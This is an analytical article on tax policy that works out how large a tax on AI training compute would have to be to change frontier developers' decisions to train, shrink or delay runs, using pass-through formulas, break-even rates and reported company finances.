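# How large a training-compute tax must be to change frontier developers' decisions

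## What is a training-compute tax, and what would count as success?

A training-compute tax is a charge on the computation that companies use to build artificial intelligence (AI) models. Its supporters hope that making computation more expensive would lead to fewer, smaller or later training runs, and that this would lower the risk of a catastrophe caused by someone misusing a very capable model or by its developers losing control of it. By that standard, the tax succeeds only if it changes the plans of a few very well-funded companies, regardless of how much money it raises.

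### Training runs and compute

The word "compute" can mean the hardware that AI runs on or the amount of calculation that the hardware performs. Training compute is an amount of calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. The amounts are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a one followed by 26 zeros.

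Developers build a large model in stages. In pre-training, the model acquires general knowledge from an enormous body of data. In post-training, developers refine it, for instance with examples of a particular task or human feedback on its answers. Once the model is in use, it consumes more compute each time it answers a request, a process called inference. Training compute excludes inference, although a popular model can eventually use many times as much compute for inference as it did for training.

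A frontier training run produces a model at or near the leading edge of capability. According to research cited in the same article, the compute used to train notable and frontier models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and May 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such figures, reports that OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of its GPT models until GPT-5 broke the pattern. The length of training runs has also grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, though Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep a run to about nine months at most.

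The final training run produces the model that a company releases. Before that run, the company experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data, tests ideas, and trains whole models that it never releases. Research compute includes all of this work as well as the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. Even at the same rate, a tax on research compute would therefore be much larger than a tax on final runs.

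Existing rules do not settle which of the two a legislature would mean. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* finds no agreed standard for counting training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, also counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A tax that counted only the final pre-training run would have a large gap, because many of the techniques that developers apply afterward improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as an increase of more than twentyfold.

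### Ways to state the rate

A legislature could charge by the operation, by the chip-hour (one chip running for one hour) or as a percentage of the price of the compute. A percentage tax only works if there is a price to tax. Faivre and Cen (2026), in their survey of the options, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that large firms could escape a tax on purchases of data-centre compute by building their own data centres, and that a tax on internal use would make sense only per unit. With a charge per chip-hour, the tax on each operation would shrink with every hardware generation, because newer chips do more work in an hour. The Substack writer felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, prefers to count FLOP across all research activity, including failed runs, arguing that spending and chip-hours are easier to game.

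For comparison with a developer's costs and profits, though, a percentage of the pre-tax price is the most convenient form. The conversion takes one formula, which Denain and Wu use to turn FLOP into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed of the chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed a chip achieves in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Suppose, for illustration, that the tax is $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. The Nvidia H800, the chip in their calculation, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at 25% utilisation it completes about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour. If that hour costs $2, then 10¹⁸ FLOP cost about $2.25, and the $1 tax is about 45% of that cost. The compute for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $225 million before tax, and the tax would add $100 million.

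Those inputs sit inside the ranges that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, and the percentage is sensitive to them:

| Price per chip-hour | Utilisation | Pre-tax cost of 10¹⁸ FLOP | $1 tax as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 15% | $5.62 | 18% |
| $2.00 | 25% | $2.25 | 45% |
| $1.50 | 35% | $1.20 | 83% |

The same per-FLOP charge is a higher percentage tax on a developer that has cheap chips and uses them efficiently, because it spends less per FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so a per-FLOP tax on all research compute would add a smaller percentage to the cost of experiments. If compute gets cheaper while the charge stays fixed in dollars, the percentage rises.

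The rate can also vary with the size of the run. A flat tax charges the same amount for every operation, while a graduated tax charges more per operation as the run grows. A threshold exempts compute below a set amount, which spares universities and small firms. If the illustrative $1 charge applied only to compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, a run of twice that size, costing about $450 million before tax, would owe $100 million. Its average tax rate would be 22%, but each further operation would still be taxed at 45%. The average rate matters for whether a company trains at all, and the rate on the last operation matters for how large it makes the run. Faivre and Cen warn that cut-offs based on training compute are brittle and encourage firms to restructure to avoid them.

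### The wider taxes of the 2026 debate

Most people who argue about a "compute tax" in 2026 mean something broader than a tax on training compute. PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting from May, describes a levy on the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Data centre operators would pay it in one version, while in another, businesses and consumers would pay according to how many tokens (the small units in which language models produce text) they use. Supporters of these taxes mainly cite lost jobs and the distribution of AI's gains. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, a commentary opposed to the idea, also describes the tax as a charge on every unit of computation behind AI and robotics.

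Both versions are poorly targeted for slowing frontier training. A token tax falls on the use of finished models and, as Faivre and Cen observe, misses the upstream work that produces them. A tax on data-centre electricity, such as the one Virginia lawmakers have approved, reaches training but also everything else in the data centre. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo raised a related objection, telling the Journal that a general rise in the cost of computing would also slow AI's existing uses in drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. This may be tolerable at the low rates that suit a revenue tax. A rate high enough to stop a frontier developer would be much harder to impose on every user of a data centre, which is the main argument for taxing training separately.

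### Where the proposal came from

The idea of a training tax to reduce catastrophic risk goes back at least to the months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The programmer Brian Slesinsky had suggested a small tax on API calls, the requests that software sends to a language model, to discourage people from leaving models running in loops unsupervised. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, replied that this was the wrong target. In his view, the greatest danger arises when developers scale up training, whereas each call to a finished model is cheap and adds little risk. A fixed charge per call would also reward developers for training the most powerful model possible, because each taxed call would then do more.

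He proposed to tax training runs instead, "ideally in super-linear fashion" with model size, compute and data, so that doubling the size of a run would more than double the tax. He did not suggest a rate. He thought governments could enforce a training tax more easily than a tax on use, because large training runs are easier to track and, as a last resort, officials who find a model in use can ask whether anyone paid the tax on it.

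However, Mowshowitz raised an objection to small taxes that any proposed rate has to answer. The price of compute is falling quickly, so unless a tax makes up most of the cost, it delays developers only a little, at best. He was writing about API calls, but the same reasoning applies to training, where a 10% tax is offset once the price of compute has fallen by about 9%. A small tax still has some use, because without it the developer would have benefited fully from the lower price and probably bought more compute. But a developer facing a small tax can do next year what it would otherwise have done this year.

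At about the same time, Joshua Sammet and William Wale wrote a hackathon proposal on policies to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of task. They would tax training data, with a fee that depends on the quantity and type of data and on the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. In the simplest version, the fee is proportional to both the quantity of data and the number of parameters, so a study that counts common words across the whole internet would owe very little because it uses hardly any parameters. Their example sets a fee of $1 billion for a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, which they estimated was 200 times the cost of the training run, a tax rate of 20,000%. They chose $1 billion to illustrate the formula and did not base it on how developers would respond.

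Sammet and Wale disagree with Mowshowitz about the shape of the tax. They argue that a steeply rising schedule requires an accurate guess about how large a dangerous model must be. If the fee for such a model is $1 trillion and someone finds a way to build it with half the parameters, a proportional fee drops to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive. A steeply rising fee might shrink by a factor of a million. A proportional fee also removes the incentive to split the data into small batches and train in steps. These are good reasons to be wary of very steep schedules, but they apply less to a gently graduated one.

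A commenter on their post raised a different problem. The first company to train a model of a new size adds much more risk than a later company that trains a similar one, so a charge on absolute size would soon fall on companies that add little risk. The commenter suggested a threshold that moves with the leading model.

### What the tax is supposed to achieve

Sammet and Wale call their scheme a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou. A Pigouvian tax, or corrective tax, charges a firm for the harm its activity causes to others, so that the firm takes that harm into account. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists a tax on the FLOP each company uses among the possible corrective taxes on AI, with the goal of reducing wasteful computing. In the textbook version, the rate equals the harm caused by one more unit of the activity. Firms that still find the activity worthwhile after paying the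 tax may continue, and the theory counts this as a good result. A deterrent rate is instead the lowest rate that brings about a specified change in behaviour, and it may be higher or lower than the harm would justify.

A target for the tax has to specify which change in developers' decisions it seeks, because "slowing AI down" can mean several results that require different tax rates. The most demanding result is a cancelled training run. A developer deciding whether to cancel compares its whole tax bill with the rent it expects from the model, which is the profit beyond the minimum that would make the run worthwhile. It will go ahead as long as the expected rent is larger than the tax, so the rate needed to stop a run depends on how profitable the developer believes the model will be.

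A smaller run is easier to bring about, because the developer only has to decide that the last portion of compute is no longer worth its price. The price elasticity of compute measures this response as the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by one percent. If the elasticity were 0.5, for example, a 10% rise in price would cut use by about 5%. Successive GPT generations have differed by a factor of about 100 in training compute, so a run at 95% of its planned size would be nearly the same as the one planned.

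This calculation uses the price the developer pays, which can rise by less than the full tax if chip makers and cloud companies accept lower profits. Economists call the share of the tax that reaches the buyer pass-through. If pass-through is 60%, again an illustrative figure, a 50% tax raises the developer's price by only 30%. A tax rate that would be high enough with full pass-through can therefore be much too low when pass-through is partial.

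A developer will put off a training run for a year if the saving from waiting exceeds what it loses by releasing the model a year later, including any ground it loses to rivals. A permanent tax at a constant rate adds only modestly to that saving, because the developer will still have to pay the tax next year. A tax that everyone expects to expire gives developers a much stronger reason to wait, but the postponed runs may then happen together when it ends. felipecalerof describes this as an overhang, in which hardware and methods keep improving while training is restricted, and capabilities then advance faster after the restriction ends than they would have without it. A delay of a given length therefore counts for less if developers soon make up the lost time.

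The last possible aim is slower growth of compute over many years, which no single tax rate can achieve. felipecalerof distinguishes shifting the curve of progress to the right from stretching it. A one-time increase in the price of compute mostly shifts the curve, so developers reach each level somewhat later but then continue at the old pace. To stretch the curve, a restriction has to keep slowing developers as they advance. This is especially hard for a tax, because developers become willing to pay more for compute as their methods improve, so a fixed rate gradually stops slowing them. The legislature would have to set a schedule of rising rates.

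## How much of a developer's costs would the tax reach?

A 50% tax on training compute would not make a developer's work 50% more expensive. The effect on total cost also depends on how much of that cost the tax covers and how much of the tax suppliers absorb:

increase in total cost = tax rate (τ) × taxed share (s) × pass-through

The taxed share is the part of the developer's pre-tax cost that the tax applies to. The formula assumes that the developer keeps buying as much compute as before. A developer that buys less will pay less tax, so the formula gives the most that the tax can add to the developer's costs.

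Suppose, for illustration, that pass-through is complete and a developer spends $10 billion a year: $1 billion on final training runs, $5 billion on other research compute, $2 billion on inference for customers, and $2 billion on staff and everything else. A 50% tax on final runs would add $500 million, or 5%, to the developer's costs. The same rate would add $3 billion, or 30%, if it applied to all research compute, and $4 billion, or 40%, if it applied to all compute. A tax on final runs alone would need a rate of 300% to add as much as a 50% tax on all research compute.

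### What developers spend on compute

Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* covers Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Each spends more on compute than on everything else combined. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 totaled $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for inference. It calls these numbers somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports of the company's projections. The numbers for the Chinese developers are firmer because they come from share-offering documents. Compute appears to make up a similar share of OpenAI's costs. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, based on press reports of its accounts, with close to half going to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier.

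OpenAI spends only about a tenth of its research compute budget on final runs, and Z.ai and MiniMax also spend small shares of theirs. Denain and Wu put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, or about 12% for MiniMax without its Hailuo video models, whose training compute is uncertain. Combined with the cost breakdowns, these shares imply that final runs make up about 7% of Z.ai's total cost and 10% of MiniMax's.

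Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public allows a better estimate. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) concludes from the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That is consistent with the figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in those six months, of which $2.38 billion, or 27%, went to serving customers.

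Gan's 73% overstates the taxed share because it includes compute for free users, which may have cost up to $640 million, and Anthropic's own use of its Claude models. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of compute spending. Compute is also only part of total cost. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives first-half revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, which imply costs of about $17 billion. Training, research and internal use therefore made up about 35% of total cost.

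The table applies a 50% tax with full pass-through to these breakdowns. For Anthropic, the final-run column assumes that final runs take a tenth of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024.

| Developer | Tax on final runs | Tax on research compute | Tax on all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative developer | 5% | 30% | 40% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 2% | 21% | 35% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 2% | 17% | 26% |
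| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 5% | 23% | 29% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 4% | 29% | 31% |

Compute's share of Anthropic's costs seems to have fallen from 70% in 2025 to 53% in early 2026, partly because sales and marketing costs, which include the fees of cloud companies that resell Claude, grew sixteenfold in a year. The share then rose to 57% in the third quarter, or 64% without a one-off $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute that quarter, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts total operating expenses at $17.5 billion. A legislature that bases a tax rate on one year's accounts could easily misjudge the tax's effect in the next.

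These company-wide shares understate how much the tax would matter to a decision to develop a new model, because they include costs, such as reseller fees, that arise only once there is a model to sell. Even if we count all of Anthropic's staff and other costs as research, research compute is 59% of its non-inference costs in Epoch AI's 2025 breakdown. A 50% tax on research compute would then add at least 29% to the cost of research, compared with 21% to the company's total costs.

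### Which compute to tax

A tax on final training runs alone would reach very little of a developer's costs, and the developer could reduce that share further by moving work into other stages. A tax on all compute would reach the largest share of costs, but it is open to Restrepo's objection about AI's existing uses.

Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that any narrow definition of taxable compute would let firms relabel their work, and any broad one would cover everything with a processor. He also cites a standard result in public finance, due to the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, that governments should tax final consumption rather than the inputs businesses use. That result is about raising revenue efficiently and does not apply to an input whose use endangers other people, so it is a good argument against taxing all compute but a weak one against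 taxing frontier research.

The relabelling problem is more serious. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Gan notes that when Anthropic estimated how much of its research compute went to safety work, it relied on best-effort labels for a single week. He also cites research showing that cloud providers can tell training from inference, but the tax would also need to cover some inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives, and most of the computation goes into the attempts, which are inference. Generating synthetic data is also mostly inference. A statute that defined training by the type of computation would miss much of both.

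A simpler rule would tax all of a frontier developer's compute except what it uses to serve outside customers. Companies already work out the cost of serving customers when they prepare their accounts, which is how Gan could calculate his 73%. The rule would need a separate provision for free users, and it would tax the compute that a developer's employees use when they run its models for ordinary office work. These faults are tolerable, especially since developers increasingly use their own models to do research and could move some of that research into the exempt category if internal use were exempt.

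The tax base also depends on where the chips are. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson point out in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that two recent proposals from American senators would not reach data centres abroad. If a developer runs a third of its research compute outside the taxing country and the law does not cover it, the taxed share falls by a third.

### Who bears the tax when chips are scarce?

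Pass-through depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. Let ε be the price elasticity of compute, and let η be the percentage by which suppliers raise output when the price they receive goes up by one percent. A small tax of τ percent raises the buyer's price by b percent and lowers the seller's by τ − b. Buyers reduce their purchases by ε × b, and sellers reduce their output by η × (τ − b). In a competitive market these two reductions must be equal, which gives:

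pass-through = b ÷ τ = η ÷ (η + ε)

The side of the market that can adjust less bears more of the tax. For example, if ε is 0.5 and η is 2, pass-through is 80%. If η is only 0.1, it falls to 17%, and if suppliers cannot change their output at all, it is zero.

Suppliers of compute can adjust their supply very little in the short run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If we spread the up-front cost over five years, for illustration, operating costs are about a tenth of the annual total. The owner of a finished data centre would therefore keep renting out its chips even if the price fell by more than half. Suppliers also cannot add capacity quickly. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes Anthropic's warning that most advanced chip manufacturing is in Taiwan and that efforts to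 build enough capacity elsewhere are at an early stage.

Compute is also scarce at today's prices. Anthropic tells investors that customer demand for its models exceeds its available compute. In the third quarter, it spent $5 billion, about half of its compute bill, on short-term commitments at prices it describes as significantly higher than those in its multi-year contracts. Memory may be part of the problem. According to Epoch AI, it accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, although some of that increase could come from chips carrying more memory.

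When chips are scarce, a tax on all compute would fall mainly on chip makers, memory makers and cloud companies. The rental price is already as high as buyers will bear, so suppliers would have to lower their pre-tax price to keep every chip rented. Their profit margins limit how far they can cut it. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000. With a 50% tax, the maker could keep the buyer's total at $40,000 by cutting its price to about $26,700, and it would still earn a large profit. It could absorb a tax of up to 300% without selling at a loss.

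A tax that suppliers absorb raises money but does little to slow AI. Developers would keep running the same chips and pay about the same for them. The tax would reduce the amount of compute only years later, if lower profits led suppliers to build fewer factories and data centres. η would then be higher, and more of the tax would reach developers.

The formula also assumes that suppliers compete, but a dominant chip maker with spare capacity could behave differently. In textbook models, a monopolist with constant production costs passes on half of a per-unit tax if the demand curve is a straight line, and more than all of it if the elasticity of demand is constant. Market power matters less while factories are at full capacity, because the maker then has to sell what it produces at whatever price buyers will pay.

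### Existing contracts

Long contracts make it harder to determine how much of a developer's costs the tax would reach. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by 10 November 2026 Anthropic had committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Its agreements with Google and Amazon include minimum payments that it owes whether or not it uses the capacity.

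If a new tax charges the developer for compute it has already contracted to buy at a fixed price, the supplier has no reason to share the bill before the contract ends. The developer then bears close to 100% of the tax, however scarce chips are. If the law charges the data-centre owner instead, the developer's share depends on whether the contract allows the owner to add new taxes to the price. Whom the law charges could therefore matter a great deal for the first several years of a compute tax, although it makes no difference in the textbook model.

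The contracts also limit what a developer saves by cancelling a training run. A developer that cancels avoids the tax but still owes the minimum payments, so going ahead with the run adds nothing to what it pays for chips. It will cancel only if it has a better use for them.

### Why a training tax would move chips to customers

If the tax applies only to training, a developer can avoid it by using its chips to serve customers, or a cloud company can rent the chips to another business. Suppliers therefore do not have to cut their prices much to keep chips in use. The number of chips available for training can fall even if the total number is fixed.

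The pass-through formula becomes quite simple in this case. Suppose that chips can move freely between uses and that taxed and untaxed uses are equally sensitive to price. If taxed research uses a share *a* of all AI chips, then:

pass-through = 1 − a

If the taxed activity uses a smaller share of chips, the tax lowers the general price of chips less, so the developer pays more of the tax. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. If frontier research uses a quarter of all AI chips, again an illustrative number, the developer pays 75% of the tax.

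This reverses the ranking of tax bases. In the $10 billion example, a 50% tax on all compute adds 40% to total cost with full pass-through, but only about 7% if pass-through is 17%. A 50% tax on research compute alone, with 75% pass-through, adds about 22%, or slightly less if we include the savings from cheaper chips for serving customers. The 7% and 22% figures are approximate because the formulas are exact only for small taxes. As long as chips are scarce and prices can adjust, the tax on research compute costs developers more. It is also better targeted, because it gives them a reason to do less research.

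Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which suggests that the chips would be easy to move. But he also quotes the company's warning that leased or dedicated infrastructure may suit it poorly if its needs change. Customers would probably take whatever Anthropic could offer. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times what it spent on serving them.

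That ratio also shows how much revenue Anthropic already gives up to do research. A chip-hour that costs $2 could, at the average rate, have brought in more than $13 from customers, while a 50% tax on research would add $1. The average overstates what Anthropic would earn from additional customers, since it would have to lower its prices to attract some of them and would owe fees to resellers. But Gan also infers that Anthropic values research compute above the revenue it would earn from customers, because the company holds compute back for research while customers are asking for more. A tax that is large relative to the cost of a chip-hour may therefore be small relative to the value Anthropic places on research.

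Shifting chips from training to serving customers would also make AI services cheaper and bring developers more revenue, which they could spend on later training runs. It would speed up the spread of existing models too. A government worried mainly about the next generation of models might accept this, but one also worried about misuse of current models would have less reason to.

### Developers that design their own chips

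Anthropic competes for compute with larger companies that own data centres and often design their own chips. These companies pay no market price for those chips, so lawmakers would have to decide how to value them for a percentage tax. If the law used the cost of making the chip, companies that design their own would pay much less tax. On the illustrative chip above, a 50% tax would cost $20,000 for a developer that buys it at the market price and $5,000 for one that makes it at cost. The tax would then favour the richest developers and encourage others to copy them. Anthropic is already moving in this direction with its own dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct. Nolan says Anthropic expects it to replace some of its expensive short-term compute.

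A tax per FLOP or per chip-hour would avoid this, as would a percentage tax based on what the company charges others to rent the same chips. Google, for example, has agreed to supply Anthropic with at least $114.5 billion worth of capacity on its own chips (TPUs). A tax authority could use the rates in such contracts to value the TPUs that Google uses for its own research.

A company that supplies its own compute bears the whole tax on its research, because no outside supplier absorbs part of it. The company can recover some of the cost by renting its chips to others instead, so the tax makes selling compute to competitors somewhat more attractive for Google.

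### What the income tax gives back

If the law lets a profitable company deduct the compute tax from its taxable income, the deduction further reduces what the tax costs the company but doesn't change the break-even rate. At the American federal corporate rate of 21%, each dollar of compute tax costs the company 79 cents. But the income tax also takes 21% of the profit from a successful model, so costs and revenues shrink in the same proportion.

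A legislature that wanted a stronger effect could make the tax non-deductible. Each dollar of compute tax would then reduce after-tax profit as much as $1.27 of deductible expenses, so a 50% tax would have the same effect as a deductible tax of about 63%.

Deductions are worth less to a company with no taxable profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Taxable income can differ from the published accounts, but a company without taxable profit may have to wait years to use a deduction that Google can use at once. A deductible compute tax would therefore be somewhat heavier for independent developers than for those with a profitable parent company.

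American companies can also deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it, instead of over the equipment's life. Lautz and colleagues explain that ending this immediate deduction mainly changes when the government collects its revenue. For a $100 server, an immediate deduction is worth $21. If the company has to spread the deduction evenly over five years, and a dollar next year is worth 10% less to it than a dollar today, the deduction is worth about $17.50. The change therefore costs the company about 3.5% of the server's price. Under these illustrative assumptions, bills to end immediate deductions would do very little to deter frontier training.

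Losing the write-off would affect a developer that rents its compute even less. The write-off belongs to the data-centre owner, and while chips are scarce the owner may have to absorb the loss, for the same reason that suppliers would absorb a tax on all compute.

A tax that adds little to a developer's costs can still take a large share of its current profit. Lautz and colleagues note that a 4% tax on gross receipts can take 40% of a company's net income, or even 200% if its expenses are high enough. A 10% tax on all compute, with full pass-through, would have cost Anthropic about $1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is 6% of its total expenses but 40% of the $2.5 billion it reported as adjusted operating income, which excludes stock-based pay and the donation charge. Whether such a loss would change Anthropic's plans depends on the profits it expects from its next models, which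 could be far larger than its current profits.

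## At what rate does a training run stop paying?

OpenAI and Anthropic both report operating losses while they plan larger models, so a tax that increases this year's loss will not necessarily stop them from training those models. Their decision depends on the break-even rate, the tax rate at which the developer's expected profit from the run falls to zero.

### The break-even formula

Let C be the whole cost of the run before tax, including staff as well as compute, and let s be the taxed share of that cost. Let V be the run's expected value, meaning the income the developer expects from the model over its life, minus the cost of serving its users. Later income counts for less, because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today. Without the tax, the expected profit is V − C. If suppliers absorb none of the tax, a rate of τ costs the developer τ × s × C, and the expected profit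 becomes:

V − C − τsC

Setting this to zero and solving for τ gives the break-even rate:

τ* = (V − C) ÷ (sC)

Suppose a run costs $2 billion and the taxed share is 0.6, so the taxed compute costs $1.2 billion. If the developer expects the model to be worth $2.2 billion, the profit is only $200 million, and a tax of about 17% uses it up. If it expects $6 billion, the break-even rate is 333%. Each additional $2 billion of expected value adds 167 percentage points to the break-even rate, so a legislature that slightly misjudges that value can miss the rate by a lot.

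The legislature will find V hard to observe because it is an average over outcomes that only the developer can assess. A 25% chance of a model worth $24 billion gives an expected value of $6 billion. If promising experiments lead the developer to raise its estimate of that chance to 50%, V doubles and the break-even rate jumps from 333% to 833%, but outsiders can't see any change.

These rates assume a deductible tax. If the tax is non-deductible, the developer has to pay it from the 79% of V − C that a 21% profits tax leaves, and the break-even rate falls in the same proportion:

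| Expected value (V) | V ÷ C | Break-even rate, deductible tax | Break-even rate, non-deductible tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.2 billion | 1.1 | 17% | 13% |
| $6 billion | 3 | 333% | 263% |
| $20 billion | 10 | 1,500% | 1,185% |

Partial pass-through, by contrast, raises the break-even rate. If suppliers absorb a quarter of the tax, the deductible rate for the $6 billion model rises from 333% to 444%.

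### What else could the developer do?

A developer will give up a profitable run for a more profitable alternative, such as a smaller run. Suppose half the spending, $1 billion, would produce a model worth $4.5 billion, because the second half of the compute adds less than the first. Before tax, the large run earns $4 billion and the small one $3.5 billion. The developer owes tax on $600 million more compute for the large run, so the small run is more profitable at any rate above 83%. The developer would keep making the small run until the rate reached 583%.

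The developer could also use the chips to serve customers. Tunguz, in *revenue per megawatt*, quotes the analyst Dylan Patel, who puts the base cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and says Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 million per megawatt. If compute costs $13 million per megawatt and brings in $50 million, chips that cost $1.2 billion would bring in about $4.6 billion.

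We can include these alternatives by splitting the cost of the run. Let L be the other costs that the developer avoids by not training, here $800 million, and let A be what the chips would earn in their best other use:

τ* = (V − L − A) ÷ (sC)

The simple formula applies when a developer that cancels the run can avoid buying the chips or resell them for what it paid, so that A equals their price. If the developer has already paid for the chips and has no other use for them, A is zero.

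| What the chips would earn elsewhere (A) | V = $2.2 billion | V = $6 billion | V = $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 117% | 433% | 1,600% |
| $1.2 billion, their cost | 17% | 333% | 1,500% |
| $4.6 billion, from customers | does not pay even untaxed | 50% | 1,217% |

For the $6 billion model, the break-even rate drops from 333% to 50% once the developer has customers waiting for the same chips. The 50% rate may be too low, because it assumes income of $50 million per megawatt, which is a peak figure. Still, high profits from AI services do not necessarily mean a high break-even rate for training, because they also raise the income a developer gives up by training. A developer that could earn $4.6 billion from customers and trains anyway must expect a model worth at least $5.4 billion, or 2.7 times the run's cost. The break-even rate depends on how far the model's expected value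 exceeds $5.4 billion.

The case of chips with no other use matters most if a tax arrives without warning and customer demand is weak. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, reports that only about $214 billion of the $895 billion in total commitments carries termination rights or takes effect only if certain conditions are met, such as a partner's financing or a regulator's approval. Cape Fear Advisors describe a $1.25 billion-a-month agreement with SpaceX that either side can cancel.

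A legislature could avoid part of this problem by announcing the tax 18 months before it takes effect. Developers would then consider the tax before ordering chips, while they can still avoid the whole cost. For a barely profitable run, this would lower the break-even rate from as much as 117% to 17%. But developers could also train untaxed for those 18 months.

### Developers that run out of money

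The break-even rate is the right limit for a developer that can pay for any run it expects to be profitable. Many cannot. Investors may think the model is worth less than the developer does, and a failed training run leaves lenders little to sell. If B is the most that the developer can raise for the run, the highest rate it can afford is:

(B − C) ÷ (sC)

Suppose that the developer of the $6 billion model can raise only $2.6 billion. A 50% tax brings the cost of the run to $2.6 billion, so the developer could not afford it at any higher rate, although the run would still be profitable at 300%. The developer might respond with a smaller run. At a rate of 100%, $2.6 billion would pay for a run about 81% as large, if all the run's costs shrink in proportion.

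Suppose a second developer plans an identical run and has plenty of cash. Any rate between 50% and 333% would stop the first developer's full-size run without changing the second's. A training tax may therefore stop financially weaker developers well before it affects the leaders, whose models are most likely to be dangerous in new ways. If the remaining developers gain the customers of those that drop out, their runs become more valuable. A legislature could easily conclude that the tax was working because several companies had abandoned frontier training, even though the frontier was advancing at nearly the same speed.

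The companies shortest of money seem to be those that depend on AI alone and are not among its leaders. In late October 2026, Elon Musk said debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*. Musk has reason to exaggerate, because SpaceX competes with these companies and had just borrowed $40 billion for chips.

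OpenAI is in a stronger position but depends on continued fundraising. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That excludes $2.6 billion of employee pay in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* reports that the company raised $15 billion in November, half of what it had first sought. The $15 billion would cover about four months of losses at the third-quarter pace, although OpenAI had also raised $122 billion in March.

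Anthropic could afford a high tax rate for some time. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan, and its share offering in November raised about $81 billion. If research takes two-thirds of its compute spending, as it did in the first half of the year, a 100% tax on research compute would cost about $26 billion a year at the third-quarter pace of spending. But its spending is growing quickly, so the same rate could become much harder to pay within a year or two.

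Even the largest technology companies are spending more cash than they take in. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta plans to sell $95 billion. Meta's shares fell 6.1% in a day when it raised its future spending commitments by $125 billion in October. A portfolio manager quoted in The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech’s strong earnings* (2026) said investors had "absolutely no patience right now for higher capex".

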